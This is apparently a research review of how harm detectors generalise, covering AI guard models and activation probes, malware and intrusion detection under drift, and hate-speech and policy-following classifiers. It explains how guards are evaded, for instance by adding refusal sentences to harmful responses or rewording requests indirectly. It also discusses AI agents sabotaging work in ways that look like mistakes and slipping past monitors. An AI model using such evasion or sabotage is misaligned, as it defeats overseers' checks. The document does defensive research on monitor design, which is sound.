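How training data is presented matters, as well as its amount and quality. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows that a guard model can learn very different rules from the same harmful requests, depending on how a team words them and what it puts alongside them.

Karne argues that a guard model is most useful on harmful requests that the protected model would answer, since flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little. Karne had a language model rewrite each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness without changing its aim. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the requests at the least direct level and 12 at the most direct. Four guard models flagged more requests as directness increased, so they flagged the fewest at the level where Gemma answered the most.

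An experiment on Qwen3Guard suggests that directness itself affects whether the model flags a request. Karne measured the average difference in the model's activations between the least and most direct versions of a request, then added that difference to its activations for other indirect requests without changing their text. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. It rose to 96% when Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests alone, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

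Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest. The first results column shows recall on 105 of the least direct requests, all of which the protected model answers. The next two show false positive rates on harmless requests, and the last shows average recall on 24 benchmarks not used in training. Each version's threshold flags 1% of ordinary chat requests.

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect harmless requests | False positives, harmless requests with alarming words | Recall on other benchmarks |
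|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same plus standard hard benign examples | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless ones | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same plus standard hard benign examples | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

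Rewriting the same 450 requests at three levels raised recall from 42% to 98%, although the synthetic versions added no new harmful ideas. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the rewriting model's style, because the same process produced the test requests. But recall also rose on outside benchmarks, so familiarity can't explain all of it.

But the guard also began to flag 16% of harmless indirect requests, because every indirect request in its training data was harmful. Karne then gave the harmless requests the same three levels of directness, so directness no longer predicted the label. After that, the guard flagged only 1.1% of harmless indirect requests, and recall stayed at 89%.

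Any style that appears under only one label, such as the use of alarming words, can become a shortcut of this kind. All the trained versions flagged more harmless requests containing alarming words, because the harmless training examples rarely included them. Karne reduced the false positive rate on these requests from 9.4% to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels, along with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text. These changes also reduced recall on persuasively framed harmful requests from 36% to 23%.

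### Hard benign examples can teach the wrong lesson

The standard remedy for false alarms is to add hard benign examples, which a team can take from a public benchmark. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, which collects harmless requests that models tend to wrongly refuse. This barely reduced the false alarms triggered by alarming words. It also erased the improvement on outside benchmarks, where recall fell back to 44%, and cut recall on persuasively framed requests from 36% to under 4%.

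The guard probably learned to treat indirect requests close to a harmful subject as safe, because most OR-Bench requests are written that way and all of them were labelled safe. Many disguised attacks are written the same way. The guard did worst when its training data contained no indirect harmful requests to balance the OR-Bench ones. It then caught only 4% of the requests that the protected model answers, far fewer than before any training.

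This seems to contradict what Sharma and colleagues found, since their classifiers depended on benign examples from nearby subjects. The results may differ because their harmful and benign examples came from the same generator and went through similar transformations, so style did little to distinguish them. Martin and Roger's cyberattack data had a similar safeguard, because the same imaginary users appeared in harmful and benign conversations. Nobody has tested this explanation by training one guard on matched hard benign examples and another on unmatched ones about the same subjects.

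Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that refusals of harmful requests almost always have the same label in the data behind some widely used guard models. In WildGuardMix, a training set for judging responses, all 10,651 such refusals are labelled "unharmful", as are 99.4% of those in another set, GR-Train. This happens because developers typically collect safe responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't.

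A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, whatever follows it. WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, caught 67% of the harmful responses in a test. Feng and colleagues then added a refusal sentence to the start of each response, leaving the harmful content unchanged. At least one of the three sentences they tried got 38% of all the harmful responses past the guard, whereas unrelated sentences had almost no effect. Two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly affected. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering other help. These guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that varied safe responses help.

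### Learning refusal instead of harm

Harmful training requests can also share a feature that isn't visible in their wording. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (October 2026) examined Latent Guard, a detector that compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The original recipe uses harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so a detector that predicts refusal would separate these examples as well as one that recognises harm.

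Adding harmful requests that the model answers would separate the two. The original recipe is meant to do this, but safety-trained models answer almost none of the requests in the two standard collections it draws on. Of the 15 models that Mishra and colleagues studied, 14 still refused at least 95% of the harmful examples.

What the detector learned depended on where it read the activations. When it read them just before the model's reply, it caught 44% of harmful requests in a difficult test, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same false positive rate. The median improvement within a model was smaller, about seven percentage points. To find out what the detector was detecting, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered, and found that each model's detector tended to give higher scores to the requests its own model refused. Such a detector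 is a poor check on the model, because a disguise that gets the model to answer also lowers the detector's score.

When the same method was used at the last word of the request, with the same 200 examples, its output was almost independent of the model's decision. But it caught only 23% of the harmful requests and seemed to respond mainly to wording. Even with 2,000 examples of each kind, its AUROC at that position was 0.65, compared with 0.75 for a classifier that counts words and word pairs. So a detector trained on these examples won't necessarily learn to detect refusal, but nothing in the examples makes it more likely to learn to detect harm instead.

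Larger training sets that weren't selected by the model's behaviour produced more independent probes. These sets included many harmless requests that sound alarming. Training on them made the probes very good at letting such requests through, but moved the false alarms to another kind of harmless request. When Mishra and colleagues used only alarming requests to set the threshold, one probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model itself refused about 4% of them.

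The choice of which model to fine-tune may cause a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained than from one trained to be harmless. They suspect that safety training had given the second model a broader definition of harm than the constitution's. A version trained only to be helpful also produced worse classifiers than the pretrained one, so any earlier training in how to respond to harmful requests may interfere with training the classifier.

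### What staged examples leave out

For a detector that reads activations, who wrote the training text can matter as much as what it says. In one experiment, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 5 write reasoning that leads to a chosen decision, with a motive for it. A program then feeds this text to another model, Qwen3.8-27B, and records the activations. Because Qwen generates none of the reasoning, its activations come from reading another model's decision rather than making its own. Apollo's deception probes have the same limitation when they are trained on prewritten statements. If a model represents its own intentions differently from intentions it reads about, more text of this kind won't show the detector how the model represents its own.

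Generated examples are also limited to what the generator can produce and the developers can check. Tyagi and Heimersheim raise a harder case, in which only a very capable misaligned system can write new examples of its own misbehaviour. Its developers could not easily tell whether those examples were accurate or varied, and the system might have reasons to leave some out.

Human red-teamers are more inventive, but they respond to the rules of the exercise. The bounty programme paid for answers that matched enough points on a marking scheme, and many of the most successful participants exploited the marking. For example, some got very long answers that mentioned many of the expected terms but would have been much less useful to someone building a weapon. A real attacker would have no reason to write requests that way, because they need instructions that work. A classifier trained on the winning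 reports would therefore have been trained partly to catch people trying to satisfy a grader.

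## Malware detectors tested on later malware

Antivirus companies have little need for staged examples because criminals release so many real ones. *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025) cites an estimate by the testing institute AV-Test that about 320,000 new malware samples appear every day. Researchers have collected samples for years, usually with dates, and the BenchMFC collection alone holds more than 223,000 from 2012 to 2022. They can therefore train a detector on malware from one period and test it on malware released later. As a result, malware research has the longest record of how detectors perform on harms that did not exist when the detectors were built.

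### New families and changed versions of old ones

Concept drift is a change in data over time that makes a trained model less accurate. Malware drifts in two main ways. Criminals write new families (groups of programs that share code or behaviour), and they modify old ones to add functions or avoid detection.

A modified version of an old malware family is a new form of a known harm. It is less clear whether a new family is a new category of harm, since new ransomware does the same kind of damage as older ransomware even if they share no code.

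*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) measured both kinds of drift. The system it describes, also called FARM, sorts Windows malware into families and flags a sample as unfamiliar if it is too far from every group of known samples. After training on eight families, the system had an average F1 score of 0.97 on other samples from the same early period and 0.90 on later versions of the same families. Two families still scored 1.00 on the later versions, while upatre fell to 0.72.

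They then tested FARM on eight malware families absent from its training data, and it flagged 84% of these samples as unfamiliar. It flagged almost every sample of WannaCry but only 20% of a family called vobfus. Vobfus often installs two other kinds of malware, fareit and zbot, which were both in FARM's training data. When the researchers retrained FARM without those two families, vobfus formed a clearly separate group.

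FARM failed to recognise vobfus as new, but a malware detector might still catch it, since a program that labels vobfus as zbot still raises an alarm. When a new family resembles known malware, a supervised detector can catch it more easily, even though a novelty detector is less likely to flag it as new.

### The argument over benign-only detection

Benign-only detection is appealing in computer security because nobody can collect examples of an attack that hasn't been invented. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson challenged this approach in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper about network intrusion detection (spotting attacks in the traffic between computers). They noted that researchers had published a great deal on using machine learning for this purpose, but very few organisations used it.

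Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter works well because it learns from both spam and ordinary mail. A detector trained only on benign data has to treat everything else as suspicious, which is reasonable only if the data covers nearly all benign activity, and network traffic is too varied for that. They concluded that machine learning is better suited to detecting variations of known attacks than unknown ones.

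Supervised detectors, by contrast, struggle with attacks that weren't in their training data. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Intrusion Detection* (2013) describes experiments in which a decision tree caught 95% of known attacks with a 1% false positive rate, but supervised methods did significantly worse once the test included unseen attacks. *Prepare for Trouble and Make it Double* (2022) describes the same trade-off and combines supervised and unsupervised detectors to address it.

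The later paper *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) recommends several benign-only methods for unknown attacks, including isolation forests, which flag items that can be separated from the rest with a few random splits of the data. It also warns that such detectors are more likely to misclassify spam, worms, botnets and distributed attacks.

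Comparisons of the two approaches can mislead if the detectors have different false positive rates. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) reports that LOF, a method trained only on benign traffic, adapted better to unseen attacks than the alternatives. LOF caught 5,043 of 13,261 attacks (38%), but it also flagged 2,161 of 13,261 benign connections (16%). At that rate, a network with a million benign connections a day would have about 163,000 false alarms daily.

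### Withholding one attack at a time

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) made a fairer comparison. It used CIC-IDS2017, five days of recorded network traffic containing several kinds of attack. Each item is a flow, a summary of one connection with details such as its length and packet sizes. Zaro removed duplicate flows, withheld one kind of attack at a time, and trained four supervised detectors on benign traffic and the remaining five kinds. Zaro trained two other detectors on benign traffic alone, and set the thresholds of all six to flag 1% of benign flows.

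The table shows the percentage of each withheld attack that the detectors caught, averaged over five runs. The last two columns are for the benign-only detectors. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack overwhelms a computer with traffic, and a distributed one (DDoS) does this from many machines at once.

| Withheld attack | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
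|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 99 | 98 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| DDoS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Port scan | 48 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 61 | 18 |
| Password guessing | 57 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Botnet | 94 | 21 | 28 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Web attack | 59 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

On average, each of the four supervised detectors beat both benign-only detectors, even though none had been trained on the withheld attack. The supervised detectors also caught at least 99.9% of the attacks they had been trained on.

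The averages somewhat overstate how well the supervised detectors recognise new kinds of attack, because DoS and DDoS attacks resemble each other. When Zaro withheld one, the detectors could still learn from the other. Without those two rows, the supervised averages are 65%, 11%, 13% and 8%, compared with 16% and 6% for the benign-only detectors, and only the random forest has a clear lead over the isolation forest. These averages give a lot of weight to botnets and web attacks, which had only 221 and 32 test flows in each run.

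The benign-only detectors looked much better by AUROC, averaging 0.88 and 0.90. On DDoS attacks the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.959, yet at a 1% false positive rate it caught fewer than 1% of them. An attack is caught at that rate only if it scores as stranger than 99% of benign traffic, and the autoencoder scored these attacks above most benign traffic but below the strangest 1%. Much as Sommer and Paxson argued, benign traffic includes many odd but harmless flows.

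Chance also had a large effect on the results. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three, though the runs differed only in the random sampling of data and the starting state of the models. A team that tested its detector only once on a withheld attack could easily misjudge how well it detects new attacks.

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new attacks. The detectors still caught between 91% and 99.7% of these, even after the strongest realistic alterations, which at most roughly doubled the value of a typical feature. They therefore handled this kind of alteration well, but were much worse at detecting new categories of attack. A developer who tests a monitor only on altered versions of known attacks could overestimate how well it detects new kinds.

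In a second dataset, recorded in 2018, the three supervised detectors that Zaro tested caught 83%, 71% and 28% of withheld attacks. The gap in detection rates between altered and withheld attacks recurred, though for XGBoost it was half as large as before.

Combining benign-only and supervised learning may help. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) used another version of the 2017 data and withheld two attacks: Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web form.

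| Detector | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, benign data only | 0.995 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary supervised network | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| Combined method | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The supervised network had trained on two other attacks on websites, which probably explains its success on SQL injection. It rated Heartbleed as safer than almost all benign traffic. The Heartbleed result resembles the example of harms A and B in the theory section, where training on one harm caused a detector to miss another on the opposite side of the benign data.

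The combined method converts each flow into a point on a sphere and learns to reduce

average of d(b, b′)² + average of (1 − d(b, a))²

where b and b′ are benign flows, a is a known attack, and the distance d runs from 0 for identical points to 1 for opposite ones. The first term pulls benign flows together, and the second pushes known attacks to the far side of the sphere. At test time, the detector flags whatever is far from the centre of the benign flows.

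Ye and colleagues trained their clothing detector in a similar way, and labelled shirts made it much worse at finding boots. The labelled attacks did not have that effect here, perhaps because there were 11 kinds. But two withheld attacks are weak evidence, and Zaro excluded Heartbleed because the cleaned data contained only 11 flows of it. The paper also does not report recall at a threshold set on benign data, the measure on which Zaro's detectors did so badly.

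*Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023) gives some independent support for combined detectors. It found that adding anomaly detection to a supervised classifier improved AUROC when either of two attack classes was missing from the training data. In general use, the combination detected about 3% more attacks but produced significantly more false alarms.

### Time-ordered tests

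The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data and train on the rest. With malware, this gives the detector information from the future. Suppose a family first appears in March 2024 and researchers collect 1,000 samples of it. A random split with 80% for training puts about 800 of them in the training set, whereas a detector built at the end of 2023 would have had none. The test then measures how well the detector recognises a family it was trained on.

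Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues set out a stricter method in *TESSERACT* (2019), a study of Android malware detectors. It has three rules:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. The benign and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same dates. If the benign apps are older, a detector can succeed by recognising old apps.
3. The share of malware in the test must be realistic, since too much malware inflates precision.

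They also proposed a single score for how well a detector ages. For N test periods with scores f(1) to f(N), it is

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three successive periods has an AUT of 0.775. AUT is an average of these scores, with the first and last periods counting half as much as the others. Because it is an average, a detector that starts well and then gets much worse can have the same AUT as one that is mediocre throughout.

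According to Guldemir and colleagues, the TESSERACT study found that performance was up to 50% lower on later malware than in tests using random splits. They also cite Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), who found that an Android detector's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. If precision stayed at 0.99, the detector was missing about 38% of malware by then.

Detection can worsen even over a few days. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested on the latest 30%, the convolutional network's miss rate on known attacks rose from 0.05% to 3.8%, though the tree-based detectors' miss rates barely changed. Thresholds set to flag 1% of earlier benign traffic flagged between 1.4% and 1.6% of the later traffic. Average recall on withheld attacks also fell, from 76% to 70% for the random forest and from 26% to 18% for the convolutional network.

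These tests depend on accurate dates, because a wrong date can put later malware into the training set without anyone noticing. Accurate dates are hard to get. For *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), Kalný, Jureček and Stamp used Windows files from EMBER2024, a large malware dataset. They discarded about 10% of the samples because the creation date inside the file didn't fit the date it was first submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service.

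### How much retraining recovers

The standard remedy for drift is to retrain the detector on recent samples. Constant retraining takes a lot of resources, so several studies have looked for ways to retrain only when the data has changed. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, tested one such method on five families of Android malware.

1. They sorted each family's samples by date and divided them into batches of 50.
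2. A clustering program grouped the samples in each pair of neighbouring batches. For each sample, they calculated (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The result is close to 1 when clusters are compact and well separated.
3. If the average of this number changed by more than 0.05 from one pair of batches to the next, they assumed that the family had drifted and trained a new classifier. It learned from 25 recent samples of the family and 25 samples of a different family.

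Retraining only after drift gave an average accuracy within 1% of training a new classifier for every batch, and it required 256 models instead of 423. Both methods were much more accurate than a classifier trained once on the first batch.

With 25 new samples per model, the drift-triggered method trained on 6,400 labelled samples of the drifting families, compared with 10,575 for constant retraining. The method saves computing, but a company would still have to label the remaining samples. Every batch contained a single family, so somebody had to identify each sample's family before the program could look for drift.

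Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, repeated the experiment with 30 newly labelled samples per retraining and more ways of detecting drift. For a small neural network with the same clustering method, average accuracy was 0.825 without retraining, 0.948 with retraining after drift, and 0.967 with constant retraining. Retraining only after drift achieved 87% of the accuracy gain from constant retraining and trained over 58% fewer models. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of one batch of samples and counts how many later samples fall outside it, generally worked better than clustering. A method that only recognises unusual data is suitable here because a false alarm merely causes an unnecessary retraining.

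The benefit of retraining is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers chose each model's settings using its accuracy on test samples from its own batch, and call the results an upper bound. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned every model in the same way. However, the model they never retrained was tuned only on the first batch and then tested on all the others, while constant retraining used settings tuned to every batch in the test.

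Some of the dates in Mishra and Stamp's data must be wrong, because the earliest samples of all five families are dated 29 February 2008, months before the first Android phone went on sale. The classifier without retraining learned from the earliest batch, so if samples in that batch were misdated, it could have done poorly on the rest for reasons unrelated to age. The follow-up used a version of the same collection, with some samples dated as early as 2005.

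Neither study included benign programs. The classifiers distinguished malware families from one another, so the results show how quickly a family's appearance changes but are weak evidence of how much malware an ageing detector would miss. Mishra and Stamp also noticed that an old classifier's accuracy sometimes recovered, probably because criminals had reused old variants. A detector retrained only on the newest samples might therefore miss old malware that returns.

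Guldemir and colleagues studied how many samples FARM needs to learn a new malware family. FARM stores unfamiliar samples until at least ten form a tight group, then uses the average of that group to recognise later members. With about ten samples, its F1 score averaged 0.85 across the eight new families. After it had collected at least 100 samples and retrained fully, the score was 0.94. Recall for the vobfus family rose from 45% to 98%. FARM can assign most of the 100 samples to the new family itself, so an expert might only have to examine the original ten.

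Other attempts to detect drift automatically have had mixed results. Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on successive periods and measured how much their rules changed, to see whether this predicted a later drop in accuracy. The correlation was positive for every pair of families in only one configuration, which used two-month periods, and no method was best throughout. Each new tree also needs labelled samples from its own period, and they note that reliable malware labels often arrive after a significant delay.

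### What carries over to AI monitors

Time-ordered testing also suits monitors for AI agents. A team could train a monitor on transcripts from one generation of agents and test it on transcripts from the next, with different tools and tasks. A random split would put near-copies of the same staged incident in both the training and test sets, making the monitor look better than it is. Martin and Roger trained and tested in separate settings, which avoids part of this problem but doesn't show how well a monitor works on transcripts from a new model.

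Benign drift also matters for AI monitors, and a team can measure it without harmful examples. If a monitor's false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.6%, as in Zaro's test, a million harmless transcripts would produce 16,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The team could regularly reset the threshold using recent transcripts if nearly all of them were harmless, but it still wouldn't know the monitor's recall.

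Retraining carries over much less well to monitors for AI agents. Malware is plentiful, and analysts usually label it eventually. If one antivirus product misses a sample, another may catch it, or a victim may report the damage. A company can retrain a commercial guard model in a similar way if users attack it every day. But serious misbehaviour by AI agents is rare, and successful sabotage may always look like an ordinary mistake. If a team retrained its monitor only on the incidents the monitor had caught, the new version would probably miss the same kinds of misbehaviour as the old one.

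Drift detection would not solve this. Every sample in the Android batches was malicious, so a change in the malware changed the whole batch. In the earlier example of 100 harmful transcripts in a million, a batch of 50 would have a 0.5% chance of containing one or more. An alarm based on batch averages would respond to new customers or new software long before it responded to a new kind of sabotage. FARM has the same weakness because it waits for ten similar samples, and a team trying to prevent a serious incident can't wait for that many.

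One possible advantage for AI developers is that, after confirming a single incident, they could run the same model in the same situation many times and collect more examples if it misbehaves again. But these examples would all show one model misbehaving in one way, so a monitor trained on them would be much like a malware detector trained on a single family.

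## Moderation classifiers and AI guard models facing new kinds of harm

Whether a post counts as hateful depends partly on the platform's rules, which change, whereas antivirus analysts can usually agree on whether a program is malicious. A moderation classifier can therefore become outdated either because people say new things or because the platform bans something they were already saying. When only the rule has changed, a sentence describing the new rule might be enough to update the classifier.

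### Hate-speech classifiers on unfamiliar datasets

Some of the best-known early work built better tests. HateCheck (2021) groups short posts by a single feature, such as a slur or a negated insult, so that developers can find weaknesses that an average score would hide. ToxiGen (2022) is a large set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and most of the hateful ones contain no slurs. OpenAI's 2022 moderation system relied on active learning, in which developers repeatedly select rare or uncertain items from live traffic and label them. Public tests become less useful if classifiers are trained on them. *HateBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0.999 on HateCheck, and suggests that the service's training data may have included some of the test.

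Recent studies still find that detectors perform very differently across datasets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on four datasets. HateBenchSet contains AI-generated posts, and the other three contain social media posts written by people. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Collection | Llama Guard 3 | Cardiff-RoBERTa | LFTW-RoBERTa | Detoxify |
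|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | 85.3 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| HateXplain | 79.9 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 63.5 |
| Davidson | 75.8 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 73.6 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 55.5 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 71.8 |

Llama Guard 3 had the best score on two of the collections and the worst on another. Although Cardiff-RoBERTa was trained on 13 hate-speech datasets, it scored 22 points lower on Measuring Hate Speech than on Davidson.

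Some of these drops may come from differences between the test sets rather than from unfamiliar kinds of hate. F1 depends on the share of hateful posts in the test. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 84 when half the posts are hateful, but 73 when a fifth are. The collections also define hate differently. Measuring Hate Speech gives each post a severity score, so researchers have to decide where on that scale hate begins.

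In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) compared three versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 17 tasks from nine datasets. One version had only a prompt, another had trained on dozens of other hate-speech datasets, and a third had trained on the target dataset as well. Most scores are F1 averaged over the possible labels.

| Tasks | Prompt only | Trained on other datasets | Target dataset included | Share of the gain recovered |
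|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | 30% |
| The five that only ask whether a post is hateful, sexist or offensive | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 54% |

Much of the missing gain was on tasks with their own system of labels, such as sorting sexist posts into subtypes that no other dataset uses. On six tasks, the model did worse after training on the other datasets than it did with the prompt alone. Three of these tasks ask whether an abusive post has a particular target, and Edman and colleagues suspect that their datasets differ in their guidelines or in how they collected posts. The share of training posts labelled as targeted is 51% in one dataset, and 85% and 88% in the other two. The prompts didn't include the annotators' guidelines, which might have supplied some of the missing information.

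Training only on English also made the model worse in other languages than the untrained version, especially at recognising slurs. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally beat the untrained model on HateCheck's tests in other languages. More training on a familiar form of a harm can evidently make a model worse at detecting an unfamiliar form.

### Unfamiliar targets and implicit wording

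In real posts, some insults are aimed at certain groups more than others. People often compare Muslims to terrorists, for example, so a classifier can learn that pairing without learning that the comparison is derogatory whatever the target. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, tested this by generating about 364,000 synthetic posts in which every insult or threat appears equally often with every target.

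The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to identify threatening language. After training on posts written by people, the model scored 73.8 on similar posts but only 56.6 on balanced synthetic ones. Training on a comparable number of synthetic posts instead raised its score on synthetic posts to 76.1 and lowered its score on posts by people only slightly, to 73.0. The synthetic data is noisy, though. An expert checked 800 posts from a companion test set, generated in the same way, and found that about 24% were mislabelled.

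Implicit hate is a different problem because it may contain no insult. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes earlier work in which language models' representations separated explicit hate well but grouped implicit hate with harmless posts. A detector trained only on benign posts would presumably also have difficulty with implicit hate.

The detectors that need the least compute may lose the most on unfamiliar data of this kind. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, a 2025 paper, compared training a whole embedding model with training only a linear layer (a probe) on top of it. The probe was less than two percentage points worse on the dataset it was trained on but up to seven points worse on others, so a team that tested it only on familiar data would miss the larger gap.

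Changes in harmless text can also cause failures. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the HateBench tests with posts from newer language models. Among posts about gay people, Perspective API correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, so only 15% of the posts it flagged were hateful. The wrongly flagged posts included plain praise. The problem had not appeared with the older models' posts.

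Zhang and colleagues tried to improve detectors by making the training data more varied. They had GPT-4o describe the people likely to have written hateful 4chan posts, added more general character sketches, and prompted eight language models to write in character about 34 identity groups. A generated post counted as hateful if at least four of six AI judges labelled it hateful. A classifier trained only on this synthetic text had an average F1 of 77.5 on the four collections in the table above, close to Cardiff-RoBERTa's 78.5.

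Variety helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. With 10,000 training examples, a classifier averaged 72.4 when the examples covered five groups and came from one language model. It averaged 74.7 with 34 groups and one model, and 76.4 with five groups and eight models. (The paper's text gives somewhat different averages for these runs, but in the same order.)

### Hate about new topics

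Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on six topics that emerged after researchers had collected many of the existing datasets: hostility towards Asian people, ageism, vaccines, masks, the riot at the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 540 synthetic posts about these topics raised its F1 from 61.0 to 76.7. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the commercial models given only a prompt, scored 69.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected between 1% and 5% of the hateful posts about ageism, masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot.

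The definition of hate speech may explain much of the apparent advantage of examples over prompts. Zhang and colleagues labelled posts using a definition that covers race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin, but doesn't mention age, masks, vaccination or politics. If the commercial models received the same definition, they were following it when they let posts on those topics through. GPT-4o-mini scored 85.5 on hostility towards Asian people and 81.5 on the war in Ukraine, the two topics that the definition does cover. An extra line in the prompt might have achieved much of what the 540 examples did, but the comparison didn't test this.

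### Guard models given a written policy

Meta designed the original Llama Guard (2023) so that developers could replace its list of forbidden categories, which is in the prompt, without retraining the model. When Meta tested this by substituting the categories from OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard did about as well as OpenAI's own service. However, both lists covered hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so this mainly tested new wording for familiar categories.

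*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on much less familiar rules. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies in eight fields, including finance, law, education and human resources. Language models with weak or no safety training wrote examples that broke the rules, and the researchers had these rewritten into harmless examples on the same topics.

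The original Llama Guard caught 6% of violations in law and 47% in cybersecurity. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. On rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%.

A guard can achieve high recall on this benchmark by flagging many harmless examples too. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of violations in the legal domain, more than any other guard, but its F1 score there was only 62. Assuming harmful and harmless examples were equally common, flagging everything would score 67, and Llama Guard 2 must have flagged about nine in ten harmless examples. By the same calculation, Granite Guardian 3B wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless examples in finance but 48% on messaging platforms.

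Kang and colleagues' main results show that coverage is patchy, but not how much a written rule would improve it, because they compare different guards rather than the same guard with and without the relevant rule.

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a detector that depends on a written policy, requires no training and works in three steps.

1. A search program finds the passages of the policy most similar to the text under review.
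2. One language-model agent argues that the text breaks the policy or could cause harm, and another argues that it doesn't. They normally have two rounds of debate.
3. A third agent gives the text a score from 1 to 3 for breaking rules and another for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and 2 or 3 means safe.

To test the system on a new policy, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced its safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. The system classified 100 edits, half of them vandalism, and got 90% right. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to follow written policies, also got 90%, while the ordinary model it is based on got 86%.

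A difference of four edits is too small to show that the debate helped. The ordinary model's score also suggests this task wasn't very new to it. Wikipedia's rules are public and the edits come from a 2010 collection, so the model may have learned a lot about both in pretraining.

In another test, CourtGuard applied European privacy and copyright law to 33 cases, and a legal expert agreed with it on 31. However, the expert was reviewing the system's verdicts and reasoning, and people are more likely to agree with an answer just after reading an argument for it.

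The policy's coverage made more difference. With gpt-oss-20b as the underlying model, accuracy on the JailJudge benchmark was 81.7% without a retrieved policy, 84.0% with one policy and 88.7% with two. With Llama 3 70B, the first policy lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 82.3%, and adding the second raised it to 87.0%. A detector that follows a written policy closely will miss whatever the policy leaves out.

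### When a description can replace examples

A description is most likely to be enough when the model already has the relevant concepts and lacks only the rule. A bank that bans gambling advice doesn't have to teach a language model what gambling is. The same is probably true of adding age to a definition of hate speech.

Descriptions are less useful when the boundary depends on many small, unwritten judgements, as in the datasets whose labels seem to follow different standards for which posts have a target. They can also leave out details that examples would show, which may be why Sharma and colleagues' trained classifiers beat a larger prompted model.

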